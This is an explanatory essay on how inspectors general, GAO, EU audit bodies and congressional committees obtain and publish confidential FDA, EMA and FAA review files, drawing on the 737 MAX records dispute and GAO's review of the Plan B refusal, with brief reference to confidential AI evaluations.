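# Auditing regulators that review in confidence: the FDA, the EMA, the FAA and AI evaluation

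## What does it mean to audit a regulator that reviews in confidence?

A company that wants to sell a new medicine or a new type of airliner must first persuade a public regulator that the product is safe. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews airliners. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses most wholly new medicines. Each regulator works from a confidential file that contains the applicant's data on one product and the regulator's own internal reviews, minutes and correspondence. The public can read some of that file, often only after the decision, but never sees the rest.

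Inspectors general, audit offices and ombudsmen, all covered by the term "audit body", have some legal right to examine a regulator's records after a decision and report on them. Legislative committees can examine the records too. These outsiders normally reconstruct how the regulator made its decision, without making the decision again. Their reports are the closest that nearly everyone else will get to seeing the file.

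Can a trusted auditor check a regulator's confidential files on the public's behalf? This question now applies to AI as well as to medicines and aircraft, because governments have begun to test advanced AI models in confidence. AI evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards, and some of the results would be dangerous to publish. Auditors have examined drug and aircraft files for decades, so their record is a good place to look for an answer.

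### What a file contains and who reads it

In the United States, the company's part of a drug's file is the new drug application. The FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)* dates the requirement for one to 1938 and says reviewers must be able to decide from it whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, whether the labelling is right, and whether the manufacturing methods and controls will maintain the drug's quality. An older FDA handbook, also titled *New Drug Application*, lists as many as 15 sections. They cover the drug's chemistry, the animal studies, the human trials, how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and how the company makes and packages it.

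FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists, pharmacologists and microbiologists each review their own part of a drug application in writing. More senior officials weigh the reviews and sign the decision. The application is the company's account of the drug, although the FDA's *Step 4*, a guide for patients, describes it as the full story. An auditor will usually most want the papers that the agency adds, which contain the reviewers' doubts and the reasons their superiors gave for accepting or overriding them.

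In Europe, a company sends a similar dossier to the EMA, where a committee of experts nominated by the member states assesses it. The European Commission then grants or refuses the licence.

An aircraft manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves a design. The supporting file contains drawings, engineering analyses, laboratory and flight test results, and safety assessments that estimate how likely each failure is and how bad its effects would be. FAA engineers and test pilots examine some of this themselves. For much of the rest, the FAA relies on delegated certification, which lets the manufacturer's staff make findings of compliance on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturer may therefore hold part of the record, and an auditor who asked only for the FAA's papers would miss it.

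### Why much of it stays closed

*Policy on disclosure of Food and Drug Administration records*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the FDA to make "the fullest possible disclosure" of its records. The agency may withhold a record only if the law forbids release or if it can foresee that release would harm an interest that an exemption protects. The main interests the policy names are personal privacy, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the agency's need for frank internal deliberation.

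Privacy is the easiest reason to accept, since trial records describe the illnesses of real people. Trade secrecy covers a wider range of material. Officer, Meyers and Smyth (2022), in a law firm's note on drug submissions, quote a definition that includes any commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making goods. A rival who could read a competitor's manufacturing section would get the results of years of development without doing the work. Confidentiality for the sake of frank deliberation, by contrast, protects the regulator. Reviewers who expect every memo to be published may write blander ones, or may raise awkward points by telephone and leave no written record. That is a fair worry, but the same protection also covers the documents most likely to show that the agency's staff disagreed with a decision.

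Security matters more for aircraft than for medicines, because a detailed account of an aircraft's weakness could help an attacker. It matters even more for AI, because others can use a full description of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards to bypass them too.

How much stays confidential also depends on timing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) bars the FDA from revealing that an application exists before it sends an approval or tentative approval letter, unless the application's existence is already public. If it is public, the FDA still can't release the data until approval, but its commissioner may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data, for instance for an open meeting of outside advisers. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), treats this rule as a continuing obstacle to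 explaining why companies withdraw applications.

The FDA makes much of a drug's file public once it approves the drug. Under the 2001 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FDA has since amended, it released summaries of the safety and effectiveness data, most trial protocols, reports of adverse reactions with the names removed, and its correspondence with the applicant. A 2007 statute also required the FDA to post its reviewers' reports soon after it approved a wholly new drug. Manufacturing methods, production and sales figures, and exact formulas generally stayed confidential. Under the 2001 rule, the FDA released the undisclosed safety and effectiveness data in full only after certain later events, such as the final withdrawal of the drug's approval or the point when a generic copy could be approved.

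Confidential review can leave the public with an incomplete account of why a regulator rejected a product. When the FDA rejects a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter (CRL) with its reasons, and for years outsiders mostly learned those reasons from the company. According to the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), an internal analysis in 2015 found that companies announcing a rejection had left out 85 percent of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns. The agency began publishing the letters in July 2025. That September it promised to release new ones promptly and posted 89 previously unpublished letters. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* say that companies have since become more forthcoming, although redactions and unpublished meeting minutes still leave gaps.

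The FDA then suspended publication of its rejection letters in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company filed a petition, and posted 14 more in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. By November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) was reporting another apparent pause. An agency that opens its files as a matter of policy can close them within months, whereas an auditor's access usually rests on statute.

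### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about government, so it is hard to say whether a given agency is accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European governance, the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens proposed a narrower definition that an observer can check. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

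Scholars disagree about the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens agrees with those who think that an official who cannot face consequences is only providing information. But he avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity that destroys a career.

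Publication alone does not make an agency accountable under this definition. Bovens calls open government a very important prerequisite because it can give a forum the information it needs, but nobody in particular has to read a published document or ask questions about it. The FDA could publish every letter it writes without having to answer for any of them. An audit body with access to confidential files can question the agency even if the public never sees those files, and much of the case for confidential auditing depends on this.

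The internal papers also help with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Many people contribute to a decision, and outsiders struggle to tell who did what. A published approval letter carries one signature, but the file behind it may show that three reviewers objected and one official overruled them.

### Who can look, and to whom they answer

The closest outsider to an American regulator is the inspector general (IG), who runs an independent audit and investigation office inside a department. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of them. The relevant IG sits in each agency's parent department, which is the Department of Health and Human Services for the FDA and the Department of Transportation for the FAA. The health department's IG is the older of the two. Congress created the post in 1976, after congressional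 investigators had found widespread mismanagement and weak internal auditing in the department. The Inspector General Act of 1978 spread the model to other departments. Its Senate sponsors wanted to end the conflict of interest that arises when auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit.

The Act only partly ended that conflict. Under the U.S. Code, the President appoints each departmental IG with the Senate's consent, but the IG works under the "general supervision" of the department's head and reports to both that head and Congress. The secretary and Congress are therefore entitled to hear a finding about the FDA first, even if the secretary dislikes it.

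The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has no such tie to a department, because it works for Congress. GAO traces its authority to a 1921 law on the use of public funds, and it still measures much of its success in money. In fiscal year 2024 it counted about $67.5 billion in financial benefits for the government, alongside 1,232 other improvements. Congress requests or mandates nearly all of GAO's work, but GAO says that Congress does not tell it how to do the work or what to find. Other national audit offices, such as Britain's, also report to their parliaments. Bovens notes that the mandates of several such offices have grown to cover the efficiency and effectiveness of spending as well as its honesty and legality. Without that broader mandate, an audit office could say little about how a regulator approves a drug.

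The European Court of Auditors focused more on the accounts. It is the EU's external auditor, with a member from each EU country, and it checks whether EU bodies raise and spend money properly and get value for it. The EU says that the Court "does not have legal powers". Its annual reports go to the European Parliament and the Council, which, according to the Court's *Institutional relations*, use them when they decide each year whether to sign off the Commission's handling of the budget.

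The European Ombudsman, whom the Parliament elects, examines complaints about the same agencies. The Ombudsman looks for maladministration, which is a failure by an EU body to act lawfully, fairly or by good administrative practice. The office can investigate the EMA and recommend a change, but it cannot order one.

Legislative committees can demand documents and testimony and can publish what they obtain, and their members vote on the regulator's budget and on the laws it applies. They therefore have more power over the regulator than any auditor does, but they also have more reason to pick targets for political effect, because they answer to their chamber and ultimately to voters.

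The committees can supply every part of Bovens's definition themselves, but the audit bodies mostly cannot. They can question a regulator and say publicly that it fell short, but as Bovens observes of ombudsmen and many audit chambers, they usually cannot enforce the improvements they suggest. Parliament has to press the minister, who presses the agency. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability, or "accountability in the shadow of hierarchy". The regulator faces no consequences unless somebody with power over it takes up the auditor's report.

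Whether such an arrangement is good enough depends on what accountability is for. Bovens says it can let citizens control those who govern them, restrain the abuse of power, and help agencies learn from their mistakes. A restricted report, which only cleared or authorised people may read, could restrain abuse quite well, since officials who know that somebody will read the file have a reason to behave. It could also teach the audited agency something, though not the other agencies that never see it. It looks weak for popular control, because voters would have to trust that their representatives had read the report and acted on it. Bovens saw a similar imbalance in the EU's agencies in 2007, when courts, the Ombudsman and the anti-fraud office were watching them increasingly closely but their link to elected bodies remained very indirect.

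### Following the rules and being right

Bovens mentions an existing distinction between accountability for procedure and for product. In auditing, this corresponds to the difference between a process audit and a merits review. A process audit examines whether the right people at the regulator made a decision, followed the rules and documented what they did, while a merits review examines whether the decision was scientifically or technically right.

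A process audit checks whether a regulator followed its procedures, while a merits review checks whether its decision was right, so the two can reach opposite conclusions about the same approval. Suppose a regulator approves two drugs in the same month. For the heart drug, every reviewer signs on time and the minutes are complete, but the statistician has accepted an analysis that counts patients who dropped out of the trial as recovered, and the drug doesn't work. A process audit would find no fault with this approval, but a merits review would. For the asthma drug, the head of the office meets the manufacturer without keeping a record, overrules the reviewers and never writes the memo that the rules require. But the reviewers had misread the trial, and the drug works, so only the process audit would find fault with this approval.

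Auditors have good reasons to prefer the process question. The rules are written down, nobody can dispute that a memo is missing, and an accountant can spot the gap without knowing any pharmacology. Process also bears on merit. Without the memo on the asthma drug, a later reader cannot tell whether the head of the office saw the reviewers' mistake or did someone a favour and happened to be right. But a process audit of the heart drug would find no fault, and so would reassure the public about a medicine that does not work.

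The standard forms of inspector general work focus mainly on process but don't entirely exclude the merits of decisions. The Congressional Research Service divides the work into performance audits of whole programmes, narrower inspections or evaluations, and investigations of individual misconduct. None of these repeats the scientific review of an application, but a performance audit may examine whether a programme is effective, which for a drug regulator comes close to examining whether its approvals were right.

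## What may auditors see, and what may they publish?

American law lets auditors see nearly all of a drug or aircraft file, with one awkward exception at the FDA, but gives them much less freedom to publish. An auditor who reads a company's secrets must keep them confidential, much as the regulator must. Only legislators are largely exempt from that duty.

### Inspectors general and "all records"

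The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave every inspector general (IG) access to "all records" of the department that bore on the IG's work, and the U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General* (2010) shows that wording still in force. By then the FBI had begun to withhold some records from the Justice Department's IG, arguing that other statutes restricted who could see them. In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, largely agreed. It concluded that the right to "all records" did not always override the laws that protect grand jury material, wiretaps and consumer credit reports.

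The opinion worried people well beyond the Justice Department, because any agency with a confidentiality statute could try the same argument. Critics came from both left and right. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, stated its view in the title of *All Means All*. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on All Means All*, its director told Congress that an IG needs an unrestricted view of the agency. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Obama Administration’s Defiance of Inspectors General* proposed new wording that would give IGs access "notwithstanding any other law".

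Congress adopted nearly that phrase in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, an IG now has timely access to everything available to the department, despite any other law, unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly mentions the IG and limits that access. The Attorney General still decides on access to grand jury material. Congress has also written some express limits for security work. For example, the U.S. Code lets the Treasury Secretary stop that department's IG from auditing certain sensitive matters or reading information about them.

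An inspector general (IG) can subpoena companies, including aircraft manufacturers that may hold part of the record, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The IG can also hire outside experts to help read the records. But the law does not let an IG subpoena a federal agency. If the FAA unreasonably refuses to provide a record, the IG's statutory remedy is to report the refusal to the Secretary of Transportation, who supervises both the FAA and the IG. The IG's right of access is very wide, but enforcing it inside the department depends on the secretary's cooperation or on pressure from Congress.

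The access law does not give an IG any new right to publish. It expressly does not authorise disclosing to the public anything that another law keeps secret.

### GAO's route to court

GAO can sue agencies, which IGs cannot do. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* requires agencies to give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the information the office needs about their activities, and allows GAO to inspect their records to get it. GAO may evaluate a federal programme on its own initiative, and it must do so if either chamber of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks.

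When an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can send a formal request to its head, who has 20 days to describe the record and explain the refusal. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to the President, the White House budget director, the Attorney General, the agency and Congress. After another 20 days, GAO can sue in the federal district court in Washington.

Congress barred such suits in three situations:

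- The record concerns activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.
- A statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to the Comptroller General.
- The President or the budget director certifies that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations, and that the record belongs to one of two categories the government may withhold from the public, internal deliberations or law enforcement files.

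Commercial secrecy is not a ground for that certificate, so the White House could not use the certificate to keep a manufacturer's design data from GAO. It could still use it to withhold memos in which a regulator's staff argued about the design.

GAO first used its power to sue in 2002, to get information about an energy task force chaired by Vice President Dick Cheney. Two senior House Democrats had asked GAO to investigate the task force after reports that political donors had attended its meetings. GAO asked who had attended, how the task force chose them and what the work had cost. Cheney's office supplied some expense records but disputed GAO's authority to investigate. David Walker, the Comptroller General, dropped a request for minutes and notes as a compromise, then sued for the rest.

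In December 2002, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. He held that Walker lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to have a personal and concrete injury. He found that Walker himself had lost nothing and that the harm to Congress was too vague, particularly because no chamber or committee had subpoenaed the information or authorised the suit.

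GAO called the ruling wrong but did not appeal, and argued that it applied only to the case's unusual facts. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* treated that limit as less certain, since nothing in the opinion clearly confined the ruling to presidents and vice presidents. It also explained why GAO's power to sue could matter even though GAO had never used it before this case. When GAO sought records on United Nations peacekeeping in 2000, the State Department negotiated access after a formal demand, and the Defense Department did so after GAO filed the report that must precede a lawsuit. Agencies would have less reason to negotiate if they stopped believing that GAO could sue.

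In 2017 Congress amended the law to confirm that the Comptroller General may sue to obtain records, and directed courts to recognise that authority. This addresses the judge's objection that Congress had not clearly backed the suit, and makes GAO's threat to sue more credible than it was in 2003. But it may not be enough, because standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot waive by statute, so a determined agency could still contest a suit.

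GAO has less power than an IG to obtain records held by private companies. It can subpoena a company only for records it already has a right to see, either by law or by the company's agreement. GAO staff must keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency's head must, and they face the same penalties for leaks. But the statute does not authorise anyone to withhold information from Congress.

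### The FDA's trade-secret ban

One exception to GAO's access comes from the FDA's statute, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* prohibits anyone from revealing a "method or process" that is a protected trade secret and that the FDA obtained from sources such as drug applications. Officials may share it within the Department of Health and Human Services and with courts hearing cases under the Act. The department's IG can therefore read it, but this permission doesn't cover GAO, which is outside the department.

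In 1978 Attorney General Griffin Bell concluded that the ban on releasing trade secrets applied even to committees of Congress. The Office of Legal Counsel's *GAO Access to Trade Secret Information* (1988) extended that conclusion to GAO, because GAO was part of the legislative branch and so could have no better claim than the committees, and because the specific ban overrode GAO's general right to records.

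Congress soon undid half of that reasoning through a paragraph in a budget law. *FDA's Ability to Protect Trade Secrets From Congress Is Constrained*, in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, described the paragraph as little noticed. It provided that from January 1990 the ban would not authorise withholding information from either chamber, or from a committee on matters within its jurisdiction. The paragraph did not mention GAO. One could argue that GAO now shares the exception as an arm of Congress, or that Congress listed the bodies it wanted to exempt and left GAO out.

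The FDA settled on a reading between the two. GAO (2010) explained in a letter to two senators that the FDA would give it trade secrets only for a study requested by the chair of a relevant committee or subcommittee, and only if the request specifically mentioned trade secrets. GAO pointed out that it could therefore see a document when working for the chair but not when doing the same study for the committee's senior minority member.

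The ban on sharing trade secrets should matter little to an auditor who wants to know whether a drug works, but in practice it has caused delays. The FDA's *Sharing Nonpublic Information With Federal Government Departments and Agencies* (2002), an internal procedure that its drug centre revised in 2022, defines a trade secret as something directly related to making a product. That covers a manufacturing process but would not usually cover trial results. The FDA's *Disclosure to other Federal Government departments and agencies* (2022) generally allows the agency to share most other business information under a written promise of secrecy. But the FDA did not store trade secrets separately, so its staff had to go through whole files and redact the trade secrets before GAO could read anything. In one review of contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, GAO waited six months for a complete copy of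 one document because the FDA had wrongly marked parts of it as trade secrets.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Government Accountability Office Improvement Act of 2011* (2012) backed a bill to end the argument by stating that the FDA's statute does not limit GAO. A 2013 version, as summarised by the U.S. Congress, kept the clause, but the law that passed, the U.S. Congress' *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017* (2017), did not. It names only the Social Security Act, because the health department had used that statute to deny GAO a national database of newly hired workers. The U.S. Code's *Access to Certain Information* still named no other statute in April 2026, but it states that the omission does not weaken GAO's rights elsewhere.

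So Congress has neither endorsed the FDA's reading nor overruled it. The drug centre's 2022 procedure still forbids staff to share trade secrets with federal bodies outside the health department unless the owner consents in writing. It doesn't settle the question, because it does not mention GAO and its examples are all executive agencies. In practice, a committee chair can lift the restriction with one sentence in a request letter. The restriction matters when GAO works for the minority party or on its own initiative, which is when the majority may be least interested in an audit.

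### Committees and the freedom to publish

Party control matters just as much when Congress asks for files directly. The FDA's *Disclosure to Congress* (1977), a regulation still in force, opens all of the agency's records to Congress when the chair of a committee or subcommittee requests them on committee business. A member who asks alone gets only what any citizen would get. The law firm Covington tells corporate clients in *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022) that most other agencies will probably comply with a relevant committee's request but may give individual members' requests less priority.

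A congressional committee can subpoena an agency or company that refuses to hand over papers. If the refusal continues, the House or Senate can vote to hold the person responsible in contempt, refer the matter for prosecution or go to court. These remedies work better against companies than against agencies, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and the President can claim executive privilege. Disputes with agencies often end with a negotiated agreement that lets the committee view the papers.

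Committees differ most from auditors in what they can do with the information they obtain. The US Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that nobody may question members of Congress "in any other Place" about what they say in their chambers. Courts have extended the protection to committee work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that neither he nor his aide had to answer for the meeting. The Court did not protect his arrangement to have a private publisher print the papers, and in 1979 it refused to protect a senator's newsletters and press releases.

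A congressional committee can print a manufacturer's confidential email in a hearing record, even if an FAA employee could be fired or prosecuted for releasing it. The company cannot sue the committee's members for publishing it. Their chamber can discipline them, and they may hesitate to publish something that would help a foreign competitor or an attacker, but those limits are mostly political.

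### What the European bodies may inspect

The two European bodies also have broad rights to read files, though for different purposes. Article 287 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions and agencies that handle EU money to send the European Court of Auditors any document it needs for its task. The Court can also inspect records on their premises. But the Court audits the use of money, so the EMA could reasonably ask why the Court needed the clinical data on a particular drug. The Court could more easily justify asking whether the EMA manages its expert assessors well.

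The European Court of Auditors cannot fine an agency that refuses, but the Treaty lets it ask the EU's Court of Justice to protect its prerogatives. The Court of Auditors publishes its reports together with the audited body's replies. Another Treaty article binds its members and staff to professional secrecy and specifically mentions information about businesses.

The European Ombudsman can act on a complaint or open an inquiry on its own initiative, and the matter does not need a link to the budget. The Ombudsman's current statute, which the European Parliament adopted in 2021, requires EU bodies to supply the information the office requests for an inquiry, and requires their officials to testify if asked. The Ombudsman can inspect confidential documents, and can see classified ones under the security rules of the body that holds them. Until a reform in 2008, an EU body could refuse access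 on grounds of secrecy if it properly explained them. The office cannot go to court to force a body to comply, but it can inform the Parliament, which must then take up the matter.

The Ombudsman may not pass on confidential documents, even to the person who complained. A researcher who challenges the EMA's refusal to release a trial report might therefore learn that the Ombudsman has read the report and thinks the refusal justified, without learning what was in it.

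### From the file to a published report

American auditors normally send a draft report to the audited agency before the public sees it. The U.S. Code's *Availability of Draft Reports* (2023) lets GAO give an agency more than 30 days to comment only if the agency shows that it needs longer and that the delay will probably make the report more accurate. The agency can use its comments to correct factual mistakes and point out passages it considers secret.

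The auditor then has to decide what to do with those passages. Sometimes a rewrite is enough. For example, an auditor can report that a company changed its manufacturing process without telling the regulator, but leave out what the process was. Otherwise, the auditor can delete the passage or prepare two reports. GAO's auditing standards, which IGs follow in their audits, require auditors to disclose that they have left something out and why.

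When security is at stake, GAO commonly produces a restricted report for authorised readers and a public version without the sensitive details. A 2008 law requires a similar arrangement when inspectors general report significant findings from their audits of government contracts. They must mark every redaction in the public version and send the complete text to specified committees within seven days. A committee's chair or senior minority member can also demand any of the underlying audits in full, and the agency must supply it within 14 days.

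That law would be a good model for audits of confidential approvals, because it shows the public where material was withheld and lets both parties in Congress read it. But it covers only contract audits. When an IG examines how the FDA approved a drug, no comparable rule guarantees the minority party a complete copy of the report.

Citizens cannot easily get around these restrictions by asking the auditor for the file. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, does not apply to GAO. In its disclosure rules, GAO (2003) promises to follow the spirit of the Act, but it has a separate rule for records from other agencies, and its duty of confidentiality covers those anyway. An IG's office is subject to FOIA, but it can claim the same exemptions as the regulator.

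### Who could read the 737 MAX papers?

A dispute over the Boeing 737 MAX shows that these rules give different readers different access to the same documents. The FAA grounded the airliner in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. During the review, the passengers' group FlyersRights filed a FOIA request for the documents the FAA was relying on. The FAA found more than 100, released some, and withheld or redacted most under FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from someone outside the government.

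The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the FAA in June 2023. FlyersRights had argued that Boeing could not expect secrecy, because the FAA's head had promised Congress transparency and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". Tatel (2023), writing for the court in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration*, replied that these general promises fell far short of an explicit commitment to release these documents. He also rejected the argument that Boeing's methods of showing compliance amounted to secret law, since Boeing had developed them for one aircraft and the FAA did not have to accept them for any other.

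The most important part of the ruling for auditors is that Exemption 4 can cover the FAA's own comments on Boeing's submissions if releasing them would reveal Boeing's information, even where the agency has analysed or reworded it. The court rejected FlyersRights' argument that the FAA could not have "obtained" from Boeing something that FAA staff had written. The FAA had released two sets of comments with redactions and withheld two others completely. A Boeing employee had declared that even tables of contents could give rivals a roadmap to the company's methods. Boeing had proposed many of the redactions, and FAA specialists accepted the vast majority of them.

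The ruling limited only what the public could obtain. The Transportation Department's IG could demand all of those documents from the FAA without redactions, along with FAA staff emails about them, and could subpoena papers that Boeing had kept. GAO could inspect the FAA's copies, and the FDA's trade-secret ban would not prevent this because it does not cover aircraft. If the FAA refused, the White House could block a GAO lawsuit over internal deliberations, but it could not block one over Boeing's designs merely because they were commercially secret. GAO would need a separate legal right or Boeing's agreement to see papers that only Boeing held.

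The House transportation committee could demand documents from both the FAA and Boeing, and it could publish them. The six aviation safety experts who supported FlyersRights in court had no such right, although they were better qualified than most members of Congress to judge the contents. The European bodies had no claim on the FAA's file and could ask only for the records of the EU's own aviation safety agency, which had reviewed the aircraft separately.

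An auditor who had read everything would still have had to write a public report. Tatel acknowledged that an agency can sometimes release its analysis of confidential information without revealing that information, and in that case the exemption does not apply. An inspector general could probably publish a finding that FAA managers had accepted a safety assessment before Boeing answered comments from FAA engineers. It would be much harder to publish the comments, or the failure rates and test results that would show whether the engineers were right.

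Secrecy harms a merits review more than a process audit. Without seeing the design, a reader can understand a finding that someone signed off too early. But if an auditor concludes that the design is safe, the evidence stays confidential, so the reader has to trust the auditor's competence as well as their honesty.

### The powers compared

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | What it can publish |
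|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Everything available to the department, unless a law expressly limits the IG; the Attorney General decides on grand jury material | Can subpoena companies; can only report an agency's refusal to the department's head | Findings, minus anything the law keeps secret |
| GAO | Most agency records; the FDA has released trade secrets only for studies that a committee chair requests in specific terms | Can sue agencies, though standing remains open to challenge; can subpoena companies only for records it already has a right to see | Findings, under the same duty of confidentiality as the agency; no authority to withhold information from Congress |
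| Congressional committee | Nearly everything within its jurisdiction, including FDA trade secrets, subject to claims of executive privilege | Can subpoena agencies and companies; enforces through contempt or the courts | Whatever it puts into its own proceedings |
| Individual member of Congress | At the FDA, only what the public can see | Nothing alone | Anything the member holds, in a speech or proceeding of the chamber |
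| European Court of Auditors | Documents it needs to audit EU bodies that handle EU money | Can ask the Court of Justice to protect its rights | Reports with the audited body's replies, minus business secrets |
| European Ombudsman | Files relevant to an inquiry, including confidential ones | Can require documents and testimony, but only the Parliament can press a body that refuses | Findings and recommendations, without the confidential documents |

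## What did auditors find in the FDA's files?

Two audit bodies have published detailed accounts of how the FDA handled disputed drugs. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005) describes how the agency refused to allow Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, to be sold without a prescription. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines 24 drugs that the FDA approved on early evidence, including the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. Without judging the science, both bodies asked whether the FDA had treated a controversial drug differently from other drugs, and both concluded that it had. GAO's conclusion is more secure because GAO counted every comparable decision and questioned the people involved.

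### The refusal of Plan B

Plan B contains a hormone found in ordinary birth control pills. It can prevent pregnancy if a woman takes it within 72 hours of unprotected sex, and it works best if she takes it soon afterward. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. In April 2003 its owner, Women's Capital Corporation, applied to sell it over the counter.

Two FDA offices normally review the first application of this kind for a class of drugs. One specialises in the type of drug and the other in over-the-counter products. Both directors sign the decision letter if they agree, and the head of the Office of New Drugs decides if they don't. The director of the FDA's drug centre can overrule all of them.

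At a joint meeting in December 2003, two committees of outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour of over-the-counter sales. The directors of both review offices and the head of the Office of New Drugs agreed. But on May 6, 2004, Steven Galson, the drug centre's acting director, signed a letter refusing the application. He wrote that the company had not shown that girls under 16 could use the drug safely without professional supervision. The company's study of how buyers would use the pill included 585 people, but only 29 were aged 14 to 16 and none were younger.

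Nearly 50 members of Congress, led by the senior minority members of three committees and a subcommittee, asked GAO to investigate. The FDA's ban on disclosing trade secrets can obstruct a study that only the minority wants, but this dispute did not concern how the pill was made. Over 14 months, GAO's staff read minutes of internal meetings, the reviewers' written assessments, internal emails and the FDA's procedure manuals. They also interviewed the reviewers, their directors, Galson, another senior manager, some of the outside advisers and both companies that had owned the drug.

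A simple check against the rulebook would have found little. GAO concluded that the FDA had followed its general procedures, and Galson had the authority to overrule his staff. But GAO called four aspects of the decision unusual:

- The officials who would normally have signed the letter disagreed with it and did not sign.
- Senior managers were more involved than in other applications to sell a drug over the counter. In January 2004, before the reviewers had finished, Galson told them that someone above them would make the decision.
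- Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether managers had decided on a refusal before the reviews were complete.
- Galson's reasoning was new. He argued that easier access might lead younger adolescents to take more sexual risks, because their judgement was less mature, and that data on older adolescents could not settle the question.

The FDA's records suggest how much its reasoning had changed. In 2002 the company had offered to study Plan B in girls as young as 12, in return for a longer period without competition. FDA reviewers declined, saying they could apply the results of adult trials to younger users. Two years later the agency refused the application for lack of data on younger users. The company could reasonably have felt that the FDA had changed its requirements, though the two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the earlier one concerned a prescription drug,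 which a girl could get only through a health professional.

### Comparing Plan B with 67 other decisions

To establish what was usual, GAO looked at every application to move a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale that the FDA decided from 1994 through 2004. There were 68, including Plan B, and the FDA had issued 94 decision letters on them. GAO checked the FDA's list against data from the manufacturers' trade association. Because GAO counted all the decisions, an unrepresentative sample could not have skewed its results.

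Refusal was fairly common. The FDA had sent refusal letters on 14 of the 68 applications and later approved eight of those 14. Plan B stood out for how the FDA refused it. Its letter was the only one of the 94 that the head of the drug centre had signed. Outside advisers had considered 23 of the applications, and Plan B was the only one that the FDA turned down after they recommended approval. GAO did not report how many of the other 22 had their support. The FDA had departed from its advisers' recommendation in only one other case. Advisers opposed over-the-counter sales of the painkiller Aleve in 1993, but the FDA approved it the next year, after the company made changes to meet their concerns.

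Comparing a decision with past ones is a good method for an auditor who isn't a scientist, because anyone can check a signature or a vote. The agency can't easily complain that outsiders imposed the standard, since it comes from the agency's own practice. The method can also reveal conduct that breaks no written rule, as it did here.

The result depends on which decisions the auditor treats as comparable. FDA officials pointed out that senior managers had also stepped in over thalidomide in 1998 and the abortion pill mifepristone in 2000. GAO replied that neither case involved a switch to over-the-counter sale. That was a fair answer to the question Congress had asked, but Plan B was the only contraceptive among the 68 applications, and politically it had more in common with mifepristone than with Aleve. If GAO had compared it with other contentious drugs, the involvement of senior managers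 would have seemed less unusual. Overruling the staff might still have seemed unusual, because managers and reviewers had agreed about mifepristone, and the commissioner signed that approval to protect the reviewers' identities. But the centre's director had overruled reviewers in order to approve thalidomide.

Comparison also measures only how much a decision differed from others. A new argument may be better than the old ones. And if an agency skipped the same necessary check on every application, no single decision would look unusual.

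### When did the FDA decide?

The most serious allegation was that managers had decided on a refusal before finding reasons for it. The head of the Office of New Drugs and his deputy told GAO that they had learned of the coming refusal from Galson and another senior manager soon after the advisers' meeting in December 2003. They also said that the direction came from the commissioner's office. Galson and the other manager denied saying so.

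The written record left the dispute unresolved. According to the minutes of a meeting on January 15, 2004, Galson told the reviewers that the commissioner's office "recommended" a refusal, but the reviewers recorded that the FDA would refuse the application. They did not finish their reviews until April. In the meantime, they gathered more studies of adolescents and presented them to the commissioner, who was not persuaded and asked for a plan to limit over-the-counter sales by age.

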